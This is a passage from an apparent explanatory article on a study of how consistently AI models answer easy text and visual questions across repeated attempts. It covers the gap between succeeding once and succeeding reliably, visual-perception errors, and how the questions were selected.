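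The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Given several attempts, they succeeded at least once on every set of variants. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

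Some gap would appear even if errors were unrelated to one another, because a model that is right 97% of the time on each attempt gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts and the failure would surprise people. This selection makes errors more common than in everyday use, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

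They do show that models can also fail in surprising ways on inputs that no algorithm has optimised. The researchers chose their first categories from mistakes that users had posted on social media and wrote new questions in ordinary language or with ordinary-looking pictures. People who saw a model count the mugs correctly in one picture would have good reason to trust it with the next one, and with the best models they would usually be right.

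Inconsistency also limits prediction, regardless of whether people and models share concepts. If a model answers the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, even a person who shared its similarity structure exactly could predict only how often it will be right, not which attempt will fail.
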